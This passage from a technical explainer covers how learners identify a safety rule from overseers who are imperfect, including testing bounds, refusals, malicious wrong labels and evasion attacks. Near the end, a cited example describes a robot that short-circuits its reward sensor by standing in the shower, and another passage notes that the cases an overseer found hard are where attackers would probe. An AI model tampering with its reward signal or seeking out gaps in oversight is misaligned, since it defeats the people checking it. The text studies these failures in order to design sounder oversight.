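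The order of d can't be improved, since some symmetric overseers force at least d/2 rounds on average.

Real complaints are probably not symmetric. A user whose harmless request was blocked has a reason to complain, while one who got a dangerous request through may have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose users report only needless blocks, and a developer proposes "only item 7 is dangerous" when the dangerous item is actually item 3. The developer will hear that item 7 is safe, but never that item 3 got through. Even if no user is malicious, these reports are the same as the worst-case overseer's, and the developer may need up to n − 1 counterexamples.

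The learner also has to know how the complaints arise. If users always report the lowest-numbered mistake, the best proposal is the last item, because every complaint then names the dangerous one. A learner that doesn't know the order can't exploit it. (With infinitely many items there is no last one, and Braverman and colleagues show that no bound on the average number of rounds is possible.)

The process ends when users stop complaining. In this model, the overseer must accept the target rule but may also accept others. The theorem therefore limits the number of releases before users are satisfied, but it doesn't guarantee that the final rule is correct.

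Users often flag an answer as wrong without giving the right one. With two possible labels, this still identifies the right one, but with k labels it rules out only one. Braverman and colleagues proved that the learner then needs at most on the order of d × k × log k rounds on average, and that some classes need that many. If d is 4 and there are 10 possible labels, d × k × log₂ k is about 130, compared with 4 for d alone, though the theorem doesn't specify the constants. When an answer can be any paragraph of text, k is so large that the bound guarantees very little.

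### Testing instead of searching

Van Heerdt and colleagues note that exact answers to equivalence queries are often unavailable in applications of automata learning, so the teacher uses random testing instead, as Angluin proposed.

The number of cases follows from the calculation used earlier for random examples. A rule with an error rate above ε gets m independent cases all correct with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. For this to be at most 5%, we need

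m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

For an error rate of one in a million, m is 2,995,731, or about 3 million cases without an error. At one minute per case, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 25 years to label them all. The 95% confidence means that a rule with a higher error rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

The number of cases needed doesn't depend on how many rules the learner might have chosen from, because the overseer tests one rule that is fixed before the cases are drawn. For an error rate of 1%, 299 cases are enough. The earlier figure of 568 was larger because it had to cover all 15 rivals at once.

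If the overseer finds an error and the learner changes the rule, the test has to start again with fresh cases. An overseer who would accept a rule with one error in the sample needs about 4.7 million cases for the same confidence.

Each new proposal is also another chance for a bad rule to pass, which is why Angluin uses more cases each time. One way to keep the total risk at 5% is to allow the first proposal a risk of 2.5% and halve the risk for each one after it. The i-th proposal then needs (ln 20 + i ln 2)/ε cases. If ε is one in a million, the first proposal needs 3.7 million cases and the tenth needs 9.9 million, although a bad proposal will usually fail long before the end of its test.

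### What testing does not cover

A system that handles 100 million inputs a day can pass this test and still make up to 100 mistakes a day.

Exceptions are also harder to find when random tests replace equivalence queries. With 20 conditions and all inputs equally likely, 3 million random cases miss a single exception about 6% of the time. With 40 conditions there are about a trillion inputs, and the same number of random cases finds the exception with a probability of less than 3 in a million. An overseer who could answer equivalence queries would have returned it as a counterexample straight away.

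PAC learning can miss a rare dangerous case, as Angluin's comparison of the two kinds of guarantee shows. Suppose exactly one string of n binary digits is dangerous. Exact identification by equivalence queries can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, while a PAC learner needs a number of random labelled strings that grows only in proportion to n. If the dangerous string isn't among them, the learner can mark any string it hasn't seen as dangerous and still meet the PAC standard. But it may well have marked a harmless string and let the dangerous one through.

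The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. Mascherbauer and Aichernig built an overseer that tests each proposed automaton on 500 random strings of 10 symbols. In their trial run, it found both counterexamples the learner needed, and they could confirm the result because they already knew the target. Testing more strings of that length would never have revealed an exception on a string of 11 symbols.

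Suppose that in ordinary use condition 3 holds whenever conditions 1 and 2 do. The rule "1, 2 and 3" then makes no mistakes in ordinary use and passes a test of any length drawn from it. But someone who can switch condition 3 off can turn 1110 into 1100, which the system allows and should block.

Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proved that this problem is general. If an attacker can change even one digit of an input, then for any nontrivial class, random cases cannot make any learner safe under every distribution. For rules like those in the running example, the number of cases needed grows at least exponentially with the number of digits the attacker can change, even when all inputs are equally likely.

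Gourdeau's remedy reintroduces a limited equivalence query. For each sampled case, the overseer checks whether the proposed rule is right on every input within a certain number of changes of that case, and returns a counterexample if it isn't. Many classes, including the one in the running example, can be learned under any distribution if the check allows as many changes as the attacker can make, but the guarantee fails again for a wide range of classes if it allows fewer. With 20 conditions and an attacker who can change two of them, the overseer's answer for each sampled case covers 211 inputs.

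## Overseers who decline to answer

A learner that picks its own questions often asks about inputs that nobody would ever meet. Baum's algorithm learns small neural networks from examples and membership queries. Baum and Lang tested query learning on targets that were themselves artificial networks, which can label any input. They then tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people answering the questions, and the attempt failed. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent.

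An overseer who doesn't know the answer does less damage by saying "I don't know" than by guessing, because the learner gets less information but no false information. How much the learner loses depends on which questions the overseer declines and on whether it helps to ask again. If each reply to the same question varied independently, the learner could repeat the question and take the majority answer. But someone who can't classify a blurred image today probably won't be able to tomorrow. Theorists therefore usually assume persistent answers, which stay the same however often the learner repeats the question, so the learner can fill a gap only by asking about other inputs. This is also the harder case, because a learner that can handle persistent answers can handle varying ones by recording the first reply and never asking again.

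### Refusals at random

The simplest model chooses at random which inputs the overseer can't label. Angluin and Slonim (1994), in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, flip a biased coin once for each input, and with probability p the overseer can never label it. Their example is the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team", where nobody can tell without more context whether "running" is a verb.

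The overseer's other labels are true, and equivalence queries still get correct answers. This is possible even though the overseer can't label every input, because counterexamples can also come from events. For example, an overseer who could not say beforehand whether an action was dangerous may find out after it has destroyed data.

Angluin and Slonim's learner handles any rule that blocks an input if at least one of m groups of conditions holds in full. As before, it starts from an input that the target blocks and switches conditions off, but it can now get stuck when the overseer declines to answer. Suppose p is 1/2 and the target is "1 and 2". From 1111, the learner needs a "block" label for 1101 or 1110, so it gets stuck only if the overseer declines both, with probability 1/4. If it reaches 1101, then 1100 is one step away. If the overseer declines to label 1100, the learner still includes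 "1 and 2" in its next proposal as a guess, along with a guess for every other input the overseer declined. Counterexamples later remove the wrong guesses.

A search with more conditions has more places to get stuck, but the total probability of getting stuck is at most p² + p³ + … = p²/(1 − p), which is 1/2 when p is 1/2. Each search therefore has at least an even chance of finding a new group, and the expected number of queries is on the order of m × n² for n conditions.

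When more answers are missing, the learner has to look further down before it gives up. If it checks every input up to d steps below the current one, the probability of failure is at most

p^(2^(d+1) − 2) / (1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the learner needs d = 4 to bring this below 1/2. With 20 conditions, 6,195 inputs lie within four steps of the input that meets them all, compared with 20 within one step. *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer* (Bshouty and Eiron, 2002) gives an algorithm that handles very high refusal rates better. For t groups, it needs on the order of (tn/(1 − p))² queries on average. If the overseer declines 99% of questions about a rule with two groups and 20 conditions, this is 16 million queries, more than the number of inputs. With 100 conditions, it is 400 million queries, out of about 10³⁰ inputs.

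These results depend heavily on the unanswered inputs being random. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* gives an example in which an adversary can leave a quarter of all inputs unanswered, and picks those that meet both condition 1 and condition 2. If every group in the target contains both conditions, the learner never gets the answer "block" to a membership query. It must rely on equivalence queries alone, and may need exponentially many. In the running example, that quarter is exactly the four inputs that the system should block.

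### Refusals chosen by an adversary

Angluin and colleagues limit the number of refusals. In their model, a limited membership query gets either the true label or a persistent "I don't know", and an adversary chooses which inputs the overseer declines to label. The learner may use more resources as the number of refusals, ℓ, grows. In another version, the adversary gives wrong labels instead of refusals.

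They also distinguish two goals. Under the strict goal, the learner's final rule must agree with the target on every input. Under the nonstrict goal, it may differ from the target on inputs where the overseer answered the learner's query with "I don't know".

Their paper traces a procedure called Delimit on the target "1 and 2" with four conditions. It begins with these questions:

| Inputs the learner asks about | Answers |
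|---|---|
| 1111 | block |
| 0111, 1011, 1101 | allow, don't know, block |
| 0101, 1001, 1100 | allow, don't know, don't know |
| 0001, 0100, 1000 | allow, don't know, don't know |
| 0000 | allow |

After the overseer answers "block" for 1101, the learner tries the three inputs one step below it. None of them gets the answer "block", so the learner goes on to the inputs below the two that the overseer declined to answer. The descent ends with five candidate rules. The rule "1, 2 and 4" corresponds to 1101, and the rules "1 and 4", "1 and 2", "2" and "1" correspond to the declined inputs below it.

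The learner then works upwards to test the candidates. The rule "2" would block 0101, which the overseer has labelled "allow", so the learner rejects it. To test the others, the learner asks about 1010 and 1110. If the overseer answers "allow" for 1010 and "block" for 1110, only "1 and 2" is left, because "1" would block 1010 and the two rules that require condition 4 would allow 1110. The learner has then found the target, even though the overseer declined five of its 13 questions, including the one about 1100.

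If the overseer declines 1010 as well, the rules "1" and "1 and 2" both fit the answers. They differ only on 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011, and the overseer has declined to judge any of these, so either rule meets the nonstrict goal.

For rules of this kind with n conditions, Angluin and colleagues proved that the learner needs at most

nℓ + n + 1

questions, including those the overseer declines. With 20 conditions and 21 refusals, that is 441. Each refusal can cost up to n questions because the learner may have to try all the neighbouring inputs, those that differ in one condition.

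### The price of a few refusals

An adversary can use 21 refusals to force the learner to make many more queries. Suppose the target requires 18 of the 20 conditions. The adversary declines to answer for the input that meets all 20 conditions and for the 20 inputs that lack exactly one. The learner must then ask about inputs that lack two or more, and the adversary answers "allow" for as long as it can.

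There are 190 inputs that lack exactly two conditions, and each is blocked by only one of the 190 possible targets. An "allow" answer therefore eliminates at most one target. After 188 such answers, two targets can remain, so the learner needs at least 189 answered questions. When the overseer answers everything, 20 questions are enough. The 21 declined inputs are only about one in 50,000, but they are the most informative. If the adversary also declines the 190 inputs that lack two conditions, the learner needs at least 1,139 answers, and the upper bound rises to 4,241 questions in total.

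Refusals add many more queries for other classes. Suppose ten yes/no labels encode the number of one of 1,024 lists. Each list has 11 items, and exactly one item in the chosen list is dangerous. A learner that gets every answer needs 20 queries, ten to find the list and ten to find the item. If the overseer declines to answer the first ten, the learner may need 11,263 queries, even if it can also propose whole rules from the class. A general method comes within ten queries of this number. It splits the learner into two copies, one for each possible label, so the number of copies can double with each refusal.

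Refusals do so much damage here because no other question reveals the number of the list. In the running example, by contrast, the answer for 1010 made up for the missing answer for 1011. An overseer who expects to decline some questions should therefore consider both how many cases they can judge and whether the class lets other answers make up for the missing ones.

An expert can act as the adversary out of self-interest, without being hostile. In *The Human-AI Substitution Game*, Yan and Zhang (2024) consider experts who are paid for each label and whom the trained system will replace. In one of their constructions, each of n rules has a cutoff, which the learner could find by binary search, and a second part that marks a single item out of n. Either part is enough to identify the rule. An expert who labels truthfully but declines all questions about the cutoff forces the learner to search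 item by item, so with 1,000 rules the number of paid labels can rise from about 10 to nearly 1,000.

Yan and Zhang's remedy is a contract that pays the expert only if the answers identify the target. A refusal then contains information. In the running example, "1, 2 and 3" and "1, 2, 3 and 4" differ only on 1110. An expert who declines to label 1110 makes these rules impossible to tell apart, so under the contract neither can be the target, and the learner can drop both. Their algorithm uses this inference to keep the number of paid labels close to the minimum, and it stops if no rule can be identified any more.

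But if the overseer declines 1110 because they honestly don't know, the target may well be "1, 2 and 3", which the learner has now ruled out. The algorithm still limits the number of labels it uses, but it may end up with the wrong rule. A learner that reads too much into an overseer's choice of cases runs the same risk.

### Inputs outside the guarantee

The nonstrict goal makes sense for a blurry digit that could be a 5 or a 7. If people can't tell which it is, it hardly matters how the system classifies it. Angluin and colleagues treat the declined inputs as borderline cases of a rule, where the right label is "irrelevant or meaningless".

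Overseers may also decline because they lack the time or expertise, or don't want to take responsibility for a hard case. The input may then have a right label that matters a great deal. If the overseer declines only 1100 and 1101, the learner can't rule out "1, 2 and 3", just as when a teacher withholds these two cases. That rule meets the nonstrict goal, even though it allows both inputs and the target blocks them.

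The algorithm chooses between the remaining rules. Angluin and colleagues mention a faster version of their algorithm that keeps every condition shared by the relevant inputs labelled "block". The resulting rule has all the target's conditions and perhaps some extra ones, so it never blocks an input that the target allows. But it may allow inputs that the target blocks, which is the wrong way to err when "block" is the safe answer. In this example it picks "1, 2 and 3".

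The learner knows which inputs are in doubt, because they are the ones the overseer declined to label. The guarantee still covers inputs the learner never asked about, since the overseer might have been able to label them and the learner would have ended up with the same rule. With 21 refusals and 20 conditions, the final rule can be wrong on at most 21 of the 1,048,576 inputs. A developer can have the system block these inputs or refer them to a person. This matters most if someone may be trying to get past the system, since the cases its overseer found hard are an obvious place to start.

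To meet the strict goal, the learner generally needs equivalence queries as well. For a target with m groups, Angluin and colleagues give an algorithm that uses n(m + ℓ) limited membership queries under either goal. It makes at most m + 1 proposals under the nonstrict goal and m + ℓ + 1 under the strict one. With two groups, 20 conditions and 21 refusals, it uses 460 membership queries and makes at most 3 proposals under the nonstrict goal or 24 under the strict one. The learner can make the extra proposals easily, but the counterexamples to them may be the inputs that the overseer declined to judge, in which case the labels have to come from someone else or from an incident.

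### Gaps with a pattern

*Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994) requires the overseer to answer any question whose answer follows from their other answers. The overseer in the Delimit example breaks this requirement. They label 0101 "allow" but decline to label 0100, although every rule in the class that allows 0101 also allows 0100.

The learner also has to reproduce the overseer's gaps, so its final rule sorts inputs into "block", "allow" and "don't know". For example, an overseer might be undecided between several rules and answer only where they all agree. If the rules are "1" and "1 and 2", the overseer declines 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011 and labels everything else.

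In this example, the learner can switch off one condition at a time from 1111, just as it would with an overseer who has no gaps. The overseer answers "allow" for 0111, "don't know" for 1011 and "block" for 1101 and 1110. So every rule the overseer has in mind requires condition 1, some but not all require condition 2, and none requires condition 3 or 4, which leaves only the rules "1" and "1 and 2". The finished system can then ask a person whenever condition 1 holds and condition 2 fails.

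With 20 conditions, the same overseer declines 262,144 inputs. The bound of nℓ + n + 1 then allows more than 5 million questions, five times the number of inputs, even though two short rules describe all the refusals.

Frazier and colleagues show that boxes and rules with several groups of conditions can still be learned when the overseer's answers have gaps. But gaps can make an easy class hard, as they do for Horn sentences, which are lists of statements such as "if conditions 1 and 2 hold, so does condition 3". Learners can identify Horn sentences efficiently when the overseer answers everything. With gaps, the task becomes as hard as learning rules with several groups of conditions that can require some conditions to fail as well as others to hold.

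Real overseers won't always be consistent. If an overseer is sure of "1 and 2" but declines 1011 because they are tired, the learner wrongly concludes that they are undecided about condition 2. The system then refers some inputs to a person unnecessarily, which is a fairly mild failure.

An overseer who can't label an input may still know how its label relates to another input's label. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) lets the overseer add facts of the form "if the rule accepts this string, it must also accept that one". In one example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track of even length and always move at the same time in opposite directions. To prove that they never land on the same square, the learner looks for a rule that accepts every starting position, rejects every position one step before a collision, and accepts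 every position that can be reached in one step from an accepted position.

Several rules may do this, so the overseer has no single right label for the positions in between. But the overseer can say that if the rule accepts one position, it must accept the next. One rule that works accepts a position if the number of squares between the tokens is even. That number is even at the start, each move changes it by two or not at all, and it would be one just before a collision. When labels are missing, Stan and colleagues' learner treats them as unknowns in a single logical formula and has a solver find values that fit, rather than splitting into copies.

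### Doubt near the boundary

Lang and Baum's questions fell where one digit shades into another, so neither random nor malicious refusals match what happened to them. Angluin and Slonim thought it more natural to model an overseer who is less certain near the border of a rule, but expected such a model to be hard to define in general and hard to work with. One approach assumes that the overseer's answers are unreliable only within a certain distance of the border, and that real cases don't come from that region.

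This works well for a cutoff between 0 and 1. Suppose the overseer is unsure about any number within 0.005 of the cutoff. A learner that keeps halving the interval will ask about a number in this grey zone by its eighth question. If it stops at the first "I don't know" and puts its own cutoff there, it can misclassify only numbers in the grey zone. An occasional wrong answer in that zone does little more harm, because it only moves the learner's cutoff to another point in or right next to the zone. If real cases never fall there, the learner makes essentially no mistakes in use.

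The same assumption doesn't hold for rules like "1 and 2". The target blocks four inputs, and switching off condition 1 or condition 2 makes any of them allowed, so all four are one change away from the border. So are the eight inputs that meet just one of the two conditions, which leaves only the four that meet neither further away. The teaching set, 1100, 0111 and 1011, is entirely in the border region, and so is every question that the learner asks when it switches off one condition at a time from 1111. An overseer who is unreliable throughout this region can't convey the rule. And if no real case came from the region, the system would never receive an input that it should block.

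## Overseers who answer wrongly

A learner knows which label is missing when an overseer declines to answer, but it can't tell a wrong label from a correct one. If it eliminates every rule that conflicts with a label, it eliminates the target at the first mistake. To tolerate mistakes, the learner has to keep rules that conflict with a few labels, and the overseer has to show enough cases to distinguish the target from the other rules despite the wrong labels.

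How many cases are enough depends on how many of them separate each rival from the target. Suppose a rival differs from the target on d of the cases the overseer means to show. If the overseer leaves out k cases, the rival survives only if all d are among them, so d = k + 1 is enough to exclude it. Now suppose the overseer shows every case but gets up to k labels wrong, and the learner picks the rule that conflicts with the fewest labels. The target conflicts with at most k. The rival conflicts with at least d − k, because at most k of the d labels that should count against it are wrong. The target is certain to come out ahead if d − k > k, which means

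d ≥ 2k + 1.

With d = 2k, k wrong labels can produce a tie between the target and the rival. A wrong label does twice as much damage as an omission because it removes a label that counted against the rival and adds one that counts against the target.

In the running example, the rule "1, 2 and 3" differs from "1 and 2" only on 1100 and 1101, and "1, 2 and 4" differs from it only on 1100 and 1110. The learner can therefore still identify "1 and 2" if the overseer labels every input but one correctly and omits that one, but a single wrong label can prevent this even when all 16 inputs are labeled. If the overseer labels 1100 "allow" by mistake and gets the other 15 right, each of these three rules conflicts with exactly one label. The learner can tell that a label is wrong, since no rule in the class fits all 16, but not which one. A correct second opinion on 1100 would show that the rule is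 "1 and 2".

If rules may have one exception, the learner doesn't notice the mistake, because "1 and 2, except on 1100" fits all 16 labels. This rival differs from the target on a single input, so one missing or wrong label can keep the learner from identifying the target.

Extra conditions make it possible to add redundant cases. With 20 conditions, ten cases are enough to identify "1 and 2" despite one wrong label, compared with three when every label is true. Four of the ten are "block" cases. One meets only conditions 1 and 2, and the other three also meet condition 3, 4 or 5 respectively. Any rule that requires a condition other than 1 and 2 wrongly allows at least three of these four. The other six are "allow" cases, three that meet condition 2 but not 1 and three that meet condition 1 but not 2. They rule out "2", "1" and "block everything". The same construction with 52 cases tolerates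 eight wrong labels.

### When it helps to ask again

An overseer's mistakes may be random, or an adversary may choose which questions the overseer answers wrongly. In either case, the answer may change when the learner repeats the question, or it may stay the same.

| | The answer can change | The answer persists |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall at random | Ask several times and take the majority | Ask about other inputs that separate the same rules |
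| An adversary chooses up to k errors | Ask until one answer has come up k + 1 times | Rely on 2k + 1 separating cases, or on another source |

Random errors are the easiest to deal with if they vary when a question is repeated. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. The learner in the running example needs four labels. If it asks for each label five times and takes the majority answer, the chance that at least one of the four majorities is wrong is below 3.5%.

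Repetition also works against an adversary who can tell only a limited number of lies, but it can take more questions than necessary. Bshouty describes a game proposed by Ulam, in which one player thinks of a number between one and a million and the other asks yes/no questions. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. If one answer may be a lie, asking each question until two answers agree takes up to 41. The lower bound from a counting argument is only 25. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. No two numbers may share a sequence, and there are only 2^q sequences, so we need 1,000,000 × (q + 1) ≤ 2^q, which first holds at q = 25. If the questioner has to fix all the questions in advance, the task is to design an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message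 so that a receiver can still read it after some symbols have changed.

Other models in Bshouty's survey limit the share of wrong answers. A limit of 10% over a whole session of 1,000 answers would allow the first 100 to all be wrong, whereas a 10% limit that holds at every point in the session would allow at most 10 wrong answers in the first 100. An overseer who is still learning the job may satisfy only the weaker, whole-session limit.

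Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, in *Learning with queries corrupted by classification noise*, call persistent noise the more stringent model because it restricts the independence that a majority vote relies on. But if the errors fall at random, the learner can still get independent evidence from different inputs. Suppose each input either meets or fails each of 20 conditions, and the overseer labels 1,000 random inputs, getting a random 10% wrong. About 125 of the inputs meet conditions 1 and 2 but not 3, so they separate the rule "1 and 2" from the rule "1, 2 and 3". About 12 of their labels are wrong, so the correct rule matches about 113 of the labels and the other rule matches only about 12.

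For some classes, no such evidence exists. If rules may have one exception, even labels for all 1,048,576 inputs don't provide it. About 105,000 of those labels would be wrong, and for each wrong label, a rival rule with one exception fits one more label than the target does.

Angluin and colleagues mention an algorithm that learns finite automata despite a high rate of random persistent errors, but only approximately and only for uniformly distributed strings. Angluin and Slonim extended their method for handling random refusals to answer so that it also handles errors in one direction. It works if the overseer sometimes allows what the target blocks but never blocks what the target allows, because the learner can then trust every "block".

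### Wrong answers and correct counterexamples

The hardest case in the table is the last, where an adversary chooses the errors and they persist. Angluin and colleagues use the term "malicious membership query" for a question that may get such an error in reply. Their learner can also make equivalence queries, which the overseer answers correctly.

In these theorems, the measure of error, L, is the number of inputs the overseer answers wrongly plus the total length of those inputs. With 20 conditions, each input has length 20, so 21 wrong answers give L = 21 + 21 × 20 = 441. The theorems don't require L to be small, but they let the learner's running time grow as a polynomial in L. If the overseer were wrong on an eighth of the 1,048,576 inputs, L would be about 2.75 million and the guarantee would be of little use.

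Kriķis (1998), in *Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries*, points out that a single false answer can make an algorithm designed for true answers return a wrong rule, report that no rule fits, run forever or crash, because the answers no longer match any rule in the class.

An overseer's answers, including the wrong ones, match some rule in the class if the class is closed under finite exceptions. In such a class, changing a rule's labels on finitely many inputs always produces another rule in the class, with a description that is only polynomially longer. Finite automata and decision trees have this property. Angluin and colleagues proved that if a learner can identify the rules of such a class in polynomial time from correct answers to membership and equivalence queries, it can also do so when some answers to the membership queries are maliciously wrong.

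Their proof wraps the original algorithm in a simple procedure:

1. Run the algorithm, and record every membership answer and every counterexample.
2. If the algorithm asks about an input that has already been a counterexample, use the label from the counterexample.
3. If a new counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, throw away all the membership answers, keep the counterexamples and start again.

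Suppose the target is "1 and 2" and the overseer wrongly answers "allow" for 1100. All the membership answers then fit the rule "1 and 2, except on 1100". The class contains this rule, so the algorithm behaves exactly as if this rule were the target and eventually proposes it, unless a counterexample exposes the error sooner. The overseer replies that 1100 should be blocked. The learner restarts with the true label for 1100, and this time every answer it uses is true. Each restart removes at least one wrong answer for good, so ℓ wrong answers cause at most ℓ restarts. The procedure never uses the value of L, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance how often the overseer errs.

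Exceptions made teaching sets enormous, but they help here because a correctly answered equivalence query can return one as a counterexample. The membership answers in this example are all consistent with the wrong rule, and only the counterexample reveals the error.

Rules with several groups of conditions, such as "1 and 2, or 3 and 4", are not closed under exceptions, but Angluin and colleagues give a separate algorithm for them. Because these rules are monotone, a counterexample showing that 1100 should be blocked also gives the learner the right labels for 1101, 1110 and 1111, whatever the overseer said about them. For two groups, 20 conditions and 21 wrong answers, the upper bounds are 443 counterexamples and 88,620 membership queries. With 21 refusals instead, the bounds were 23 and 460. The 1997 paper left open whether a better algorithm could narrow the gap.

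For some classes, lies are much worse than refusals. Suppose three of 20 items are dangerous. There are 1,140 possible trios, and each has a marker, an extra item that is dangerous only if its trio is the dangerous one. If the overseer declines four questions, asking about all 20 items still leaves the learner with at most six possible trios. But an overseer who calls everything safe makes membership queries worthless with only four lies, one for each dangerous item and one for the dangerous trio's marker. When the learner proposes a wrong trio, the overseer can truthfully reply that its marker is safe. This eliminates only that trio, so the learner may need 1,139 queries.

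*Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury, 2004) extended the positive result to the projection-closed classes described earlier. If a learner can identify the rules of such a class in polynomial time when all answers are correct, it can also do so when the membership answers include refusals or lies.

### How many false examples a learner can tolerate

Many overseers can't answer equivalence queries and only label cases as they arrive. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner that receives two streams of random examples, one of inputs to block and one of inputs to allow. With probability β, an adversary replaces an example with any input it likes. The learner must find a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of each stream. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class this is impossible unless

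β < ε / (1 + ε).

The rate of false examples must be below about 9.1% for an error below 10%, and below 0.99% for an error below 1%. More examples or computing power would not change these limits.

The proof builds two targets that produce the same data. In the running example, these could be "1 and 2" and "1 and 3", which both block 1110 and allow 0000 but disagree on 1100 and 1010. Suppose 90% of the true "block" examples are 1110 and the rest are whichever of 1100 and 1010 the target blocks. Similarly, 90% of the true "allow" examples are 0000 and the rest are whichever of the two the target allows. With β = 1/11, the adversary always inserts whichever of 1100 and 1010 is missing from the true examples with that label. On average, every 11 "block" examples then include nine of 1110, one of 1100 and one of 1010, and every 11 "allow" examples include nine of 0000 and one each of 1100 and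 1010. This is true for both targets, so the learner can't tell them apart. However it labels 1100, it is wrong on 10% of either the true "block" examples or the true "allow" examples under one of the targets.

Only 9% of all examples have wrong labels, but half of the examples that show 1100 or 1010 do. If labels were flipped at random instead, most labels on each input would still tend to be right. Kearns and Li note that for finite classes, a learner with enough examples can tolerate random flips at any fixed rate below one half.

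They also show that the limit is about right for finite classes. If β is below ε/4, a learner can pick any rule that conflicts with at most a fraction ε/2 of the examples in each stream. For the 16 rules of the running example, with ε = 1% and 95% confidence, their bound requires about 15,500 examples of each kind, far more than the 568 that were enough with true labels. Even then, the learner can tolerate only one false example in 400.

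A learner can tolerate even fewer errors from an overseer who reports only one kind of case. Suppose the learner hears only about inputs that should have been blocked, there are 20 conditions, and the target is one of the 20 rules that require a single condition. Most reports show an input that meets every condition, and the others show inputs that lack one condition the target doesn't require. If an adversary adds false reports of the input that lacks the required condition, as often as each of the other inputs lacking one condition appears, all 20 targets produce the same reports. To keep its error below 10%, the learner can therefore tolerate at most about one false report in 190. A developer who learns only from incident reports is in roughly this position.

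### Accepting a wrong rule

The theorem about malicious membership queries makes the odd assumption that the overseer is reliable about whole rules but not about single inputs. An overseer who thinks 1100 should be allowed will probably see nothing wrong with the rule "1 and 2, except on 1100" and accept it. Angluin and colleagues describe their model as a pair of oracles, one holding the target and the other a version of it with exceptions. If the same person judges both rules and inputs, both kinds of answer describe the version with exceptions, and the learner identifies exactly the rule that person believes in, including any mistakes.

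The guarantee is therefore most useful when counterexamples come from somewhere else. In *CEDAR* (2026), an agent learns an automaton for a task by putting membership queries to a language model, which it treats as fallible. It then uses the automaton to attempt the task, and a failed attempt becomes a counterexample. These counterexamples can correct systematic errors that repeating the queries would not. But the agent follows a shortest path to a state that the automaton marks as success, and it stops learning once an attempt succeeds without producing a counterexample, so it can accept an automaton that is wrong about paths it didn't take.

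A false acceptance is worse than a false label because it ends the process, and the risk grows with each wrong proposal. Suppose a learner would propose 99 wrong automata before the right one, and the overseer has an independent 5% chance of missing the error in each. The learner then stops at a wrong automaton with probability 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or 99.4%. If three reviewers with the same miss rate check every proposal, the probability drops to about 1.2% when their misses are independent but stays at 99.4% when they all miss the same errors.

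Bisht and colleagues report that their algorithm can handle errors in equivalence queries too. Still, no algorithm can recover from a false acceptance if nobody checks the rule again.

### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose that in world A the target is "1 and 2", but the overseer sincerely believes that 1100 and 1101 are harmless. In world B the target is "1, 2 and 3", and the overseer is right about everything. In both worlds the overseer gives every input the same label, rejects the same proposals with the same counterexamples, and accepts "1, 2 and 3". A deterministic learner therefore ends with the same rule in both worlds, and that rule is wrong in at least one of them. A randomised learner has the same chance of ending with "1 and 2" in both worlds, and the same chance of ending with "1, 2 and 3". These two chances add up to at most 1, so in at least one world the learner is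 right at most half the time.

The argument applies whenever the overseer's errors can make two targets produce identical answers, no matter how many questions the learner asks or how clever it is.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a version of it for agents that learn from rewards. The agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but the observed reward may differ from the true one. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the highest possible reward. A robot that suspects the shower reward could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell which of the two rewards is false.

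The proof by Everitt and colleagues pairs every world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is r in one world, between 0 and 1, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. An agent that earns a true total of 7 over ten steps in one world therefore earns 3 in the other. They conclude that if corruption can follow any pattern, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Regret is how much less true reward an agent earns than the best agent that knows which world it is in.

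Limiting the number of errors isn't always enough. Everitt and colleagues give a class of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely, and many states have high rewards. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true rewards can still lose almost as much as possible, 0.9 per step with ten risky states. The redundancy problem recurs here because the agent learns about each state's reward only from that state, so no observation can be used to check another.

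### What breaks the tie

A second source of information helps if its errors differ from the overseer's. In world A, an action that meets conditions 1 and 2 but not 3 eventually destroys data, which shows that the overseer was wrong. In world B, no such incident occurs.

The redundancy rule gives the number of sources needed when some may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues let the agent observe a state's reward from other states, at most q of which are corrupt. They proved that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, so that the majority is right. Fewer sources may be enough if they agree. For example, if at most one of two observers can be wrong and both report the same reward, the report is true, because a false one would require both to be wrong. These guarantees depend on no more than q sources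 being wrong. If ten reviewers follow the same mistaken guideline, they are all wrong on the same inputs, so a majority vote among them is no better than asking one.

A known limit on the overseer's errors can also be enough. World A requires two wrong labels, so a learner that knew the overseer gets at most one input wrong could rule out world A and settle on "1, 2 and 3". The learner can't infer this limit from the answers, because they fit a rule perfectly in both worlds.

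Knowing where the errors lie also helps, because the learner can then treat the doubtful labels as omissions and needs only k + 1 separating cases instead of 2k + 1. Suppose the learner knows that the overseer is unreliable whenever condition 3 fails. It ignores those labels, and both "1 and 2" and "1, 2 and 3" fit the rest. The learner still can't choose between them, but it knows that 1100 and 1101 are in doubt.

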